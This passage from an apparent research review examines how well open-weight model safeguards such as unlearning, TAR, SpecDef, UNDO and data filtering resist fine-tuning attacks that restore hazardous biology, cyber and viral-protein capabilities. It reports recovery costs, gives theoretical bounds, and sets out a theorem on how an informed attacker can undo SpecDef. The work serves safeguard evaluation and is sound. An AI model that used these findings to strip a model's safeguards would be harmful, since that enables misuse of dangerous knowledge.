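For each of 21 models, Hossain and colleagues report the highest score across the nine attacks and the mean across the malicious ones. They suggest that the mean also reflects how much an attacker might need to search. That is doubtful when the results are public, because an attacker can start with the method that did best. A form of fine-tuning that trains a model to put compliance ahead of its safety rules scored highest on 14 of the 21 models.

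Separate averages for accidental and malicious fine-tuning are more useful than a single combined average. One safeguard, CRL, reduced the average harmfulness score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious fine-tuning, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL, and the maximum fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. CRL may therefore help users who would otherwise weaken a model by accident, but it does almost nothing against an attacker.

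These maxima show how harmful a model can become, but not how much effort that takes. Hossain and colleagues come closer to a curve in a smaller experiment, which compares full-strength attacks with weak ones that use at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. When they tuned the settings of a safeguard called Booster against the weak attack on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or higher with every safeguard they tried in this experiment. A worst-case curve would show both results, with low harmfulness at the left for the weak attack and high harmfulness at the right for the full-strength one.

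### Counting steps to 60%

Rosati and colleagues directly measured how much effort recovery takes. They divided WMDP-Bio into 1,020 questions for the attacker to train on and 255 for testing. The attack updated all the model's weights, using six questions per step, for up to 510 steps, or three passes through the training questions. It stopped early if accuracy on the test questions passed 60% or if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. The team ran each attack with three random seeds at up to five learning rates.

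The table gives the mean number of steps to pass 60% at three of those rates. The dash marks a rate too low to train even the unfiltered version of that model effectively.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | Rate 10^-6 | Rate 10^-5 | Rate 3 × 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no safeguard | 0.48 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 0.20 | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 0.26 | more than 510 | 30 | 23 |
| GradDiff | 0.23 | more than 510 | 70 | 50 |
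| TAR | 0.29 | more than 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* | 0.41 | – | more than 510 | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR looks extremely strong, because its accuracy had risen only from 0.29 to 0.31 by step 510. At the two highest rates, it failed after about 66 steps. Averaging the steps to failure across all five rates, with the unsuccessful lowest-rate attack counted as 510, would give 169. That average would mostly reflect a learning rate that no attacker would keep after seeing the results.

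Safeguards still differ in the worst case. TAR took more than six times as many steps as the undefended Llama and about three times as many as RMU. That is a real delay, but 66 steps of six questions each use fewer than 400 questions, which is less than one full pass through the data.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that none of the earlier methods withstands ordinary fine-tuning once the attacker varies the learning rate. Their own method, SpecDef, made the model collapse at every rate in the table, but they prove that an attacker who knows about the defense can undo it.

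The TAR result also shows why a worst case applies only to the attacks that were tried. Che and colleagues tried six kinds of tampering on their TAR model and reached at most 0.36. Rosati and colleagues, who took their safeguarded models from public collections that included Che and colleagues' models, passed 0.60 with plain fine-tuning. Training data is a likely reason for the difference. Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers, while Rosati and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which are much better preparation for a multiple-choice test.

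### Why 126 steps and 10,000 steps can both be right

The strictly filtered model took 126 steps to reach 60%. O'Brien and colleagues, who built the model, reported that it resisted an attack of 10,000 steps, about eighty times as many, but the two figures measure different things.

O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers, with about 30,500 tokens in each step. The other attack trained on six questions per step. If a question and its options average 100 tokens, the 126 steps come to about 76,000 tokens, roughly 4,000 times fewer than the 305 million in the longer attack. At the prices used earlier, the longer attack cost about $42 and the shorter one about one cent, so the conflict is much larger when measured in compute than in steps.

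Learning rate could explain part of the gap. In the tests by Rosati and colleagues, the filtered model reached only 0.48 after 510 steps at a rate of 10^-5. Tripling the rate brought it past 60% in 126 steps. Two teams could therefore report very different amounts of attacker effort for the same model and data if one searched the rates less thoroughly.

The thresholds also differ, because 126 is the number of steps taken to reach a fixed score, whereas 10,000 is the length of an attack. The longer test also relied partly on the stricter set of 868 questions. Rosati and colleagues used a split of 1,275 questions, so about a third of them may be answerable from the options alone. A model that exploited all of these and guessed on the rest would score about 0.49 with no knowledge of biology. To reach 0.60, it would need to answer only 41% of the remaining questions correctly.

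It is hard to tell whether the short attack restored hazardous knowledge or taught the model to take the test. The best evidence that it at least partly taught test-taking comes from the undefended models. Llama-3.1-8B went from 0.48 to above 0.60 after ten steps, or sixty questions, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 0.51 in this test, but Che and colleagues measured 0.70 for the same model before any attack. That gap is too large to come from the choice of 255 questions. The model probably knew many answers that this version of the test didn't draw out, and a little practice may have been enough for it to give them.

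There is also evidence that knowledge matters. The test questions were not in the training data, and the filtered model took longer to reach 60% than any of the unlearned models in the table. This is expected if an unlearned model still has knowledge to uncover and a filtered model has to learn it. But the filtered model differs in architecture and size from the Llama models, so the comparison is weak without the unfiltered version's score under the same attack. Some training questions may also have taught facts that helped with related test questions.

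The simplest explanation for the unlearned models is that training uncovered knowledge they had never lost. Much of the filtered model's rise in score more plausibly came from better test-taking, because 76,000 tokens of questions can hold only a tiny part of the biology that filtering removed. The result shows that a little training can raise the filtered model's WMDP-Bio score, but it is much weaker evidence that an attacker could turn the model into a useful assistant for biological work with little effort.

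Better controls could separate these explanations. An evaluator could train the model on multiple-choice questions about a harmless subject and measure how far its WMDP-Bio score rises from practice alone. The evaluator could also score the attacked model on the stricter question set and on written answers. Applying the same tests and threshold to both attacks would then allow their curves to be combined into one worst-case curve. Until someone does this, developers who quote only the 10,000 steps and critics who quote only the 126 both overstate what is known about the safeguard.

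### A common unit for different attacks

A worst-case curve makes sense only if every attack's effort is measured in the same unit. Steps are not comparable even between two fine-tuning attacks if one uses 30,500 tokens per step and the other about 600. Attacks from different families are even harder to compare. Che and colleagues counted forward and backward passes, the two stages of processing text during training, and found that tampering took fewer of them than the best prompt attacks. An evaluator can convert these counts to FLOPs.

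*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model on their own hardware can often get past its safeguards without any training, at much lower cost than fine-tuning. On an axis of training steps, such an attack would be at zero, and the worst-case curve would start at whatever level of harmful capability the attack reached. If that level were above τ, the recovery cost would be zero steps, even though the attacker had spent time and computation. Plotting the curve against FLOPs or dollars, and counting the computation used for searching and testing as well as training, places these attacks above zero.

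## What theory says about the minimum cost of recovery

Tests can't show that a safeguard is durable, because they give only an upper bound on the effort an attacker needs. A developer who claims durability needs to prove a lower bound, meaning that no attack of a stated kind, including those nobody has tried, can succeed with less than a given amount of effort.

### What a guarantee has to specify

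Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define such a guarantee, which they call a certificate. In simplified form,

certified cost ≤ the fewest steps in which any attack in the stated class reaches the threshold.

The developer has to fix three things before this means anything:

- The class of attacks, including which weights the attacker trains, with what method and at what learning rates.
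- The data the attacker trains on.
- The threshold, which in their definition is a level of training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts that data.

A true guarantee can still be of little use. If the class contains only one attack, the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who changes the learning rate. The definition also assumes that the attacker already has the data, so it leaves out the effort of collecting that data. It counts only training steps, so a guarantee in FLOPs or dollars would have to add the compute or money spent on anything the attacker does to the model beforehand. The threshold applies to the average loss over an attack's random choices, so an attacker who repeats the attack and keeps the best run could cross it sooner.

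### Curvature and the number of steps

Rosati and colleagues look for a theoretical basis for such guarantees in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the earlier paper in which they counted steps to 60%. They start from the curvature of the loss.

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each position is one setting of the weights. At each training step, the optimiser (the training algorithm) computes the slope, called the gradient, and moves the weights downhill by an amount that depends on the learning rate. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes with position. Where curvature is high, the computed slope is accurate only over a short distance, and a long step overshoots the bottom. If L is the largest curvature, plain gradient descent works best at a learning rate of about 1/L, and above 2/L it can overshoot further with every step.

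The paper gives two formulas for the number of steps, where D is the distance from the released weights to a solution:

- Plain gradient descent: (L × D)² ÷ ε² steps to reach a point where the slope is at most ε.
- Nesterov's accelerated method, which carries momentum over from earlier steps: √(2 × L × D² ÷ ε) − 1 steps to bring the loss within ε of its minimum. This one assumes a bowl-shaped (convex) loss.

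Doubling the curvature quadruples the number of steps for plain gradient descent and adds about 40% for Nesterov's method. Doubling the distance quadruples the steps for plain gradient descent and roughly doubles them for Nesterov's method.

The proofs show only that the number of steps given by each formula is enough, although the team calls both formulas lower bounds. For gradient descent, they show that after k steps the smallest slope so far is at most L × D ÷ √k, and then solve for the k that makes this bound equal to ε. The proof doesn't rule out success in fewer steps, and the proof for Nesterov's method has the same form.

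Nesterov's formula can give far more steps than a particular loss requires. Take a loss with a single weight θ, equal to ½ × L × (θ − θ*)², where θ* is the solution. With L at 1,000, D at 1 and ε at 0.05, the formula gives 199 steps, but plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 1/L reaches the exact solution in one step, however large L is.

Rosati and colleagues also point out that no method that uses only gradients can improve on Nesterov's rate. This lower bound applies to the loss function that is hardest to minimize among those with a given curvature. To use it as a guarantee, a developer would have to prove that the released model's loss on harmful data is about as hard to minimize.

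High curvature slows training when the loss is steep in one direction and shallow in another. Suppose the loss is ½ × (10,000 × x² + y²), with x and y both starting away from zero. A fixed learning rate has to stay below 2/10,000 or x will grow without limit. Below that limit, y shrinks by less than 0.02% a step, so cutting it to a tenth takes more than 11,500 steps. This lower bound holds for gradient descent at a fixed rate. An optimiser that sets a separate rate for each direction could finish in one step, so the bound fails if the attacks considered include such an optimiser.

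Nguyen and colleagues make the same objection to earlier arguments based on the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. With a ratio of 10,000, the standard result guarantees that 1,000 steps reduce the squared distance to the solution by at least 9.5%, which doesn't rule out a reduction of 100%.

They then prove a lower bound on the loss that remains after a given number of steps of plain gradient descent. The bound equals a slowly shrinking share of the initial excess loss, minus a sum that grows with the slopes the attack meets. The proof assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction at every point, which is not true of language models. An evaluator also can't calculate the sum without running the attack, and if the slopes are steep, the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. The result is more useful for designing safeguards, since it suggests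 making the harmful loss flat near the released weights as well as unevenly curved, which their safeguard BECON attempts to do.

### SpecDef: the same answers on a steeper landscape

Rosati and colleagues prove one lower bound that applies to large networks, but it is a bound on curvature. A language model multiplies its internal signals by large tables of weights, called matrices, and each matrix stretches signals more in some directions than in others. Under the bound, the largest curvature is at least the greatest stretch of a chosen matrix, multiplied by factors that depend on the data and the rest of the network. Unless those factors are close to zero, a developer can raise the curvature by increasing that stretch.

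SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, does this without changing the model's answers. A model that multiplies its input by a and then by b gives the same output with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 1,000 and b = 0.001. But in the second version, a small change to b moves the output a thousand times as far, and the curvature of a squared-error loss in the direction of b is a million times as high. SpecDef multiplies the largest stretches in selected layers by a factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect.

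An attacker then needs a very small learning rate to keep training stable. Many language models learn nothing at rates below 10^-6, because the updates are too small to have any numerical effect. If α is large enough, any learning rate high enough to have an effect also makes training unstable and ruins the model.

In tests, SpecDef worked well against ordinary fine-tuning. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which ELM had unlearned biology, an α of 2,500 made every run collapse at all five learning rates, with average final accuracy no higher than 0.31. Resisting fine-tuning on harmful instructions required a larger α. At 10,000 and the lowest learning rate, average harmfulness reached 0.617 after about 13 steps, although at least one of the three runs collapsed. Of the values tested, only 1 million made every run collapse at every rate. On an image model, an attack restored nudity to an average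 of 119 of 205 test images without SpecDef and to none with it.

Smaller factors can help the attacker. With the Muon optimiser, recovery took an average of 316 steps on the unaltered model and 140 with α at 1,000, and no run collapsed. Repeats varied widely, but the team expects some acceleration because steeper slopes produce larger updates as long as training stays stable. This is direct evidence that the number of steps need not rise with curvature. SpecDef succeeds at high α because it leaves the tested optimisers no workable learning rate, but this practical obstacle doesn't prove a minimum number of steps.

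Even with α at 1 billion, SpecDef changed scores on MMLU and three other general tests by at most one point. Its other drawbacks are larger. It also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and people often download open-weight models to adapt them. Altering every layer of a model with 360 million parameters increased its size to 876 million. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely so that a model fits on cheaper hardware, made the altered model numerically unstable. The team tested quantisation as a possible attack, but many ordinary users quantise models as well.

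### What an informed attacker can undo

The same paper proves a limit on this approach. Let M be the greatest stretch of any matrix in the model. An attacker who knows about the safeguard, and is willing to train a model about k times as large, can reduce M to

M^(1/k).

A factor of 10,000 falls to 100 at k = 2 and to 10 at k = 4. A factor of 100 million falls to 10 at k = 8, so squaring the developer's factor only doubles the size of the model the attacker has to train to bring it down to 10.

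This theorem states what is sufficient for an attack to succeed. That is the right kind of result here, because one workable attack refutes a guarantee, but it does not establish the least effort an attacker needs. Rosati and colleagues think general attacks that take less effort are unlikely, though they acknowledge that someone who inspects the weights could reverse SpecDef itself more directly.

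Their measurements roughly fit the theorem. After they altered every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model, undoing factors of 100,000, 1 million and 10 million took about 4, 6 and 10 times as many parameters. They report that memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Ten steps had removed the original model's refusals, and if ten were still enough, the attack would take 75 seconds instead of 27. If the original attack cost one cent, the same attack on a model ten times the size would cost about ten cents.

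The theorem applies to networks that alternate matrices with simple functions. A companion theorem is meant to extend the limit to other safeguards. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and the functions between the matrices neither amplify signals much nor bend sharply. Under those conditions, changing the matrices is the only way to raise curvature indefinitely while preserving the outputs. The team argues that common architectures meet these conditions with some technical adjustments.

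Rosati and colleagues conclude that the attack threatens any safeguard that works by slowing convergence. The theorems don't quite establish this, because a developer could also try to trap the attack in a poor local minimum or start it far from a solution. The paper rejects both options, citing other research that poor minima are rare and hard to find and that a pretrained model usually starts close to a good solution for a new task. The point about distance is least convincing for a filtered model, which may have much more to learn than a model trained on the subject.

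### Whether missing knowledge gives a lower bound

These theorems concern changes that leave a model's outputs the same, so they don't apply to data filtering. Filtering might still seem to guarantee a slow recovery because the model lacks the filtered knowledge.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues examine this idea using mutual information, a measure of how much information one thing gives about another. If a developer removes a set of harmful documents that is statistically independent of everything else, the weights contain no information about that set, so the mutual information is zero. They use a very small model to show that zero mutual information isn't enough to make recovery slow. The model takes an input x of either −1 or 1 and outputs a × x, and the harmful task is to output x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so its output is always zero and gives no information about the right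 answer. The loss is ½ × (a − 1)², and one gradient descent step at a learning rate of 1 takes a to exactly 1. Missing information alone therefore can't guarantee that recovery takes more than one step.

The model recovers immediately because its input already contains everything the task requires. A filtered language model similarly keeps its reading ability and whatever general science the filter left in. The team's experiment with BERT-Tiny suggests how much this existing ability can matter. A model that had learned to distinguish two categories of news and then unlearned the distinction took an average of 252 steps to recover it. A pretrained model without that training took 75 steps to learn it, and a randomly initialised one took more than 1,000. The comparison is imperfect because the second model also lacked training on the other news categories, but not having seen the distinction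 was clearly a smaller obstacle than not having general pretraining.

The team also retested the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. In a short attack, the unfiltered model was slightly faster to reach 60% on the questions used for training. Rearranging its weights without changing its outputs made it slower than the filtered model. A small difference in steps may therefore reflect how the weights are arranged, even if the two models also differ in knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues go further and call the original evidence of resistance an artefact. That claim is too strong, because their attack used only one learning rate and fewer than 1,200 multiple-choice questions, far less text than the scientific papers in the longest original attack. They also say that their result limits what developers can certify, and that filtering may still be useful.

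All these results count steps by an attacker who already has the data. A bound on the number of examples may be more promising for filtered models, because no training method can recover a fact that is in neither the weights nor the attacker's data. Suppose a four-choice test covers 1,000 unrelated facts, none of which the model knows. If the attacker's data contains m of them, the highest accuracy the attacker can expect is

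(m + 0.25 × (1,000 − m)) ÷ 1,000.

The attacker needs at least 467 of the facts to expect 60%, whatever the optimiser or compute budget. The argument doesn't apply to an unlearned model that still has the facts in its weights.

There appears to be no published lower bound of this kind for a real language model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper with "finite-sample guarantees" in its title, but they describe it as work on curvature whose guarantees depend on specified assumptions about the attack. Proving a bound for filtering would be difficult because facts in a real subject are related, filters miss some documents, and a single review article can contain hundreds of facts. The developer would have to show how much of the hazardous knowledge a model could work out from the remaining training data.

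## Comparing recovery costs across safeguards and model sizes

Without a proven minimum, a developer can judge a measured recovery cost only by comparing it with another. Suppose an attack restores a capability to an unlearned model in 400 steps. If the same attack needs 4,000 steps to produce that capability in a model never trained on the subject, the safeguard is weak. If it needs about 400 steps for that model too, the unlearning removed about as much as a developer could hope for.

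### Three reference models

Evaluators can run the same attack on any of three reference models:

- The undefended counterpart shows how much effort the safeguard adds.
- A model trained from the start without the hazardous data shows whether a safeguard applied later left knowledge behind.
- A randomly initialised model shows whether the attacker gains anything from the released weights, which is what Henderson and colleagues wanted to know.

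In each case,

cost ratio = recovery cost of the safeguarded model ÷ recovery cost of the reference model.

Dividing by a reference model's result removes much of the variation between studies, such as differences in batch size and the quality of the attacker's data, because both models face the same attack. The choice of reference still matters a great deal. Suppose recovery takes 200 steps on an unlearned model, 4,000 on a filtered one and 400,000 on a randomly initialised one. A developer could accurately report either that the filtered model takes 20 times as many steps to attack as the unlearned one, or that it takes 99% fewer than the randomly initialised one.

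Often, a safeguarded model's recovery cost can't usefully be divided by that of its undefended counterpart. If the safeguard removed knowledge, the counterpart already has the capability at release, so its recovery cost is zero and the ratio is infinite. The counterpart is then useful only for setting the recovery threshold. A ratio is possible when the threshold is above the counterpart's starting score, as with the 60% threshold that Rosati and colleagues used.

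The reference model should also go through the attack, because it may improve too. Maiwald and colleagues took a protein model whose training data had been filtered to remove viral proteins, and fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. The rank correlation between its predictions for viral proteins and the laboratory results rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so the gap between the two models shrank by only about a fifth, from about 0.116 to 0.091.

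### Relearn time and the anamnesis index

Researchers studying unlearning for privacy used such comparisons before anyone applied them to weapons knowledge. A company that deletes a customer's data wants its model to behave as if it had never trained on that data. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, therefore measured relearn time, the number of epochs an image classifier needs to relearn deleted images. If it relearns them much faster than a classifier trained without them, it has probably retained some information about them.

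Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, turned this into a ratio called the anamnesis index, after the Greek word for recollection:

anamnesis index = relearn time of the unlearned model ÷ relearn time of a model trained without the data.

Relearn time here is the number of training steps a model needs to come within a chosen margin of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten material. An index near 1 is ideal, and one far below 1 suggests that the model still has the knowledge. In the invented example above, the unlearned model's index would be 200 ÷ 4,000, or 0.05.

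Privacy and safety researchers interpret values above 1 differently. For privacy, unusually slow relearning is suspicious because it reveals that someone tried to remove the information. A developer worried about misuse would welcome the extra resistance, which safeguards such as TAR are designed to provide.

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) use the same reference to check scores that measure unlearning. They use facts about fictitious authors so they can be sure which models have seen those facts. They retrain both an unlearned model and a reference model that never saw the facts, and consider a score trustworthy only if it rises no faster in the unlearned model. On ROUGE, a common score that counts the words an answer shares with the correct one, many models that had appeared to forget the facts relearned them faster than the reference model did.

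ROUGE was also only moderately good at separating 30 models that had trained on the facts from 30 that hadn't, with an AUC of 0.79 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). A cost ratio has the same kind of weakness, because both recovery costs depend on the score.

### Matching the starting scores

Even with a good reference, a comparison can mislead if the safeguarded models start from different scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ranks unlearning methods partly by how far accuracy rises during an attack. A method can do better on that measure by leaving accuracy higher before the attack.

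Most of the variation in a model's internal activations lies along a few directions, called the dominant components, and the rest is spread over many minor ones. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components and that relearning quickly reverses those changes. Their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor components.

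To test it, they unlearned a set of questions from Llama-3.1-8B, retrained the model on 80% of the questions and scored it on the other 20%. The table shows cybersecurity accuracy for their strongest combination of existing techniques, with and without MCU. Before unlearning, the model scored 57.6%.

| Method | Before the attack | After the attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 points |
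| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 points |

MCU cuts the rise in score by 11.3 points, of which 5.7 come from a higher starting score and 5.6 from a lower final score. The comparison model started below 25%, the score expected from guessing. If we measure each rise from 25% or the model's actual starting score, whichever is higher, the comparison model rises 12.2 points and the MCU model 5.7, which reduces MCU's benefit to 6.5 points.

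The method still appears to help. Adding MCU lowered the final score in all twelve of the paper's main comparisons, across three sets of questions, and the final score doesn't depend on the model's starting score. The size of the benefit is less certain than the smaller rises in score suggest.

An evaluator can make the comparison fairer in a few ways. The simplest is to tune each unlearning method until the released models have the same score and similar general capability, and then attack them. When the models come from other teams, the evaluator can use a fixed threshold well above every starting score, or count steps only from the point where each curve passes a shared score. Counting from a shared score ignores any effort the attacker spent reaching it.

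Matching doesn't make the models alike inside. Xiao and colleagues derive a formula for how much of the change along one component an attack reverses:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T),

where σ² is the variance of activations along that component, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. A component with a tenth of the variance takes ten times as many steps to recover by the same share. Two models could therefore have equal scores at release but very different recovery costs, depending on which components the unlearning changed. The formula comes from a linear approximation to training and describes activations, so it can't predict how many steps accuracy will take to return.

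Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, provide a clean test of whether models that behave alike are equally durable. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. They also trained a randomly initialised model to copy the oracle in the same way.

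All three models now behaved as if they knew no Korean. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two at every learning rate they tried. The copy that had started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. The pattern was the same when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division. Since the models' outputs matched before the attack, the difference must come from what the weights retained, which no test of the released model's answers could have revealed.

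### How much of the gap to filtering a method closes

This result suggested using distillation as a safeguard. Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues trained a model to unlearn a capability, then distilled that model into a randomly initialised one. The new model learned the behaviour it was shown but acquired little of the hidden capability.

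Distilling into random weights costs a large part of a full training run, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, starts the new model from

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise,

and then distils the unlearned model's outputs into it. With α at 0, nothing changes. With α and β both at 1, the new model starts from random weights. Values in between preserve some of the original model, along with some of whatever it secretly retained.

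To compare these settings, they score robustness on a scale with two references:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) ÷ (P_filtered − P_unlearned),

where each P is performance on the forgotten task after the attack. Plain unlearning scores 0, and a model trained without the data scores 1. They plot this against the developer's training steps, as a share of the steps needed to train the filtered model. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute spent. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtering for 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires someone or something to label all of it.

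The horizontal axis here measures the developer's effort, while a recovery curve measures the attacker's. The graph is useful for deciding how much to spend on a safeguard, but a robustness of 1 means only that the safeguard is as durable as filtering. If an attacker can undo filtering for $50, they can undo a safeguard that scores 1 for about the same amount.

The score can also change with the length of the attack. Suppose that after 40 steps, accuracy on the forgotten task is 0.60 for the unlearned model, 0.30 for UNDO and 0.20 for the filtered model. UNDO has then closed 75% of the gap between the other two. If the figures after 500 steps are 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, it has closed 50%. With a long enough attack, all three models would reach about the same accuracy, and the formula would divide one small, noisy difference by another.

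The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with a low α of 0.25 and tested it on biology and cybersecurity questions under seven attacks. UNDO slowed relearning compared with unlearning alone, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The team blames too little distillation, since they only had the resources to use text amounting to 0.015% of the model's original training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a longer run would fix the problem.

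### Filtering and localising knowledge during training

*Deep Ignorance* compares pretraining data filtering with post-training safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models against an unfiltered model and against versions of it trained with representation rerouting, with and without latent adversarial training. They report that filtering resisted attacks of up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training safeguards withstood.

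That wording leaves unclear whether the filtered model had recovered by the last step. Maiwald and colleagues cite the same experiment as showing that recovering the lost performance takes "up to 10,000" steps. That would make 10,000 an upper limit on the number of steps this attack needs, but it would be a lower limit if the model still fell short at the end.

A third option for developers is to let the model learn the hazardous subject in a part of the network that they can later remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) let examples labelled as hazardous update only a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes before release. The developer could also keep an intact copy for trusted users, whereas filtering would require training a second model.

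The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. When a data filter misses a document, the model learns its contents as usual, but with this method the model tends to store such material in the reserved weights even without a label. In an experiment on removing biology knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia, an attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the baseline's performance as after RMU.

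RMU is a convenient shared reference because many teams have tested it, but it's a weak one. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, an RMU model passed 60% in 23 steps at the highest learning rate. Seven times RMU's recovery effort may still be small, so a study that reports a multiple of it should also report the absolute effort.

### A 7,000-fold slowdown that no attacker pays

Rathi and Radford (2026) report a much larger multiple in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They wanted to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for something dangerous, while keeping biology. Most filters drop whole documents, but they also tried filtering single tokens, because a document about farming or politics may contain a few medical sentences. Only about 23% of the documents in their training data had no medical tokens.

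They tested two ways of filtering tokens. With loss masking, the model can read a medical token but doesn't learn to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters using each method and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data.

The 7,000 comes from this calculation:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss on medical text.

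For the largest model with token removal, the slowdown exceeded 7,000, meaning the filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. The slowdown measures the model's lack of medical knowledge at release. It doesn't estimate how much effort recovery would take, because an attacker who downloads the model doesn't have to repeat its training.

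The exact figure is also uncertain, because it seems to depend on extending the baseline curve below the range of model sizes studied. Rathi and Radford train each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size. One seven-thousandth of the largest model's compute would therefore train a model of about 22 million parameters, while they say their range starts at 61 million.

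They measured recovery in a separate experiment. The attacker fine-tunes on medical papers until the model's loss on such text matches the unfiltered model's, using whichever learning rate reaches that loss in the fewest steps. The table compares the two measures for the 1.8-billion-parameter models, with recovery cost as a multiple of the tokens needed after RMU. Dashes mark figures missing from the paper's text.

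| Method | Slowdown in pretraining | Recovery cost relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | about 30 | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | – | 3 |
| Token filtering, removal | over 7,000 | 13 |

Rathi and Radford summarise the last figure as roughly tenfold. Both columns rank removal above document filtering, but removal's slowdown is more than 230 times that of filtering, while its recovery cost is about nine times as large. A reader who mistook the slowdown for a recovery cost would greatly overstate removal's advantage.

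The RMU model began this experiment with a loss three times as high as the removal model's, which favours RMU because its loss had further to fall. Its loss still dropped steeply within a couple of steps. This is good evidence that the RMU model still contained hidden medical knowledge that the filtered models lacked.

Document filtering's ratio of 1.5 is surprisingly low compared with the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*. Leakage is one likely reason, since a document filter doesn't remove medical sentences from the documents it keeps. The studies also differ in subject, model size, unlearning method and threshold, so they don't show which of these factors matters most. They do show that no single recovery cost applies to all kinds of data filtering.

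### Protein models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters

Few teams have measured recovery cost on models that differ only in size, because each size needs its own filtered and unfiltered training runs. Maiwald and colleagues did this for protein models, which learn by predicting hidden amino acids in a sequence. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on 315 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences.

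The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for up to 5,000 steps on the 434,907 viral proteins they had withheld. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. They scored most models every 500 steps, but the language-modelling test at 3 billion parameters used only four checkpoints, from steps 500, 1,500, 3,000 and 5,000.

The table lists the compute, steps, tokens and dollars needed to restore the models' ability to predict amino acids in one group of viral proteins, mostly from viruses that infect bacteria. The compute figures come from the study. Dividing them by the compute each model uses per token gives the step and token counts, and the dollar figures use the same chip speed and price as before.

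| Parameters | Steps | Tokens | ExaFLOPs (10^18) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | at most 500 | at most 131 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 1,000–1,500 | 262–393 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 3,500–4,000 | 0.92–1.05 billion | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 3,000–5,000 | 0.79–1.31 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The largest model did not reach parity until the final checkpoint. If the team had stopped at step 3,000, they could have reported only that recovery costs more than $47.

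The attack did little harm to the models' other abilities. At 650 million parameters, loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011–0.026 nats (the study's unit of prediction error). By comparison, fine-tuning closed a gap of 0.36–0.44 nats on proteins from viruses that infect humans.

The cost of training from scratch is a useful second reference point. The 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 240 times as many tokens as the longest attack used, so a new training run would cost about $19,000 at the same prices. An attacker who starts from the filtered model pays less than half of one percent of that.

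Of the protein groups the team reports for the 650-million-parameter model, the one in the table is the slowest to recover. Proteins from dangerous pathogens on official control lists took 1.2–1.7 exaFLOPs, or $4–6. Proteins from other human-infecting viruses had recovered by the first checkpoint, for at most about $2, even though filtering had damaged the model's predictions for them the most. The headline cost therefore applies to an attacker who wants every kind of viral protein back, and someone interested only in human viruses would pay much less.

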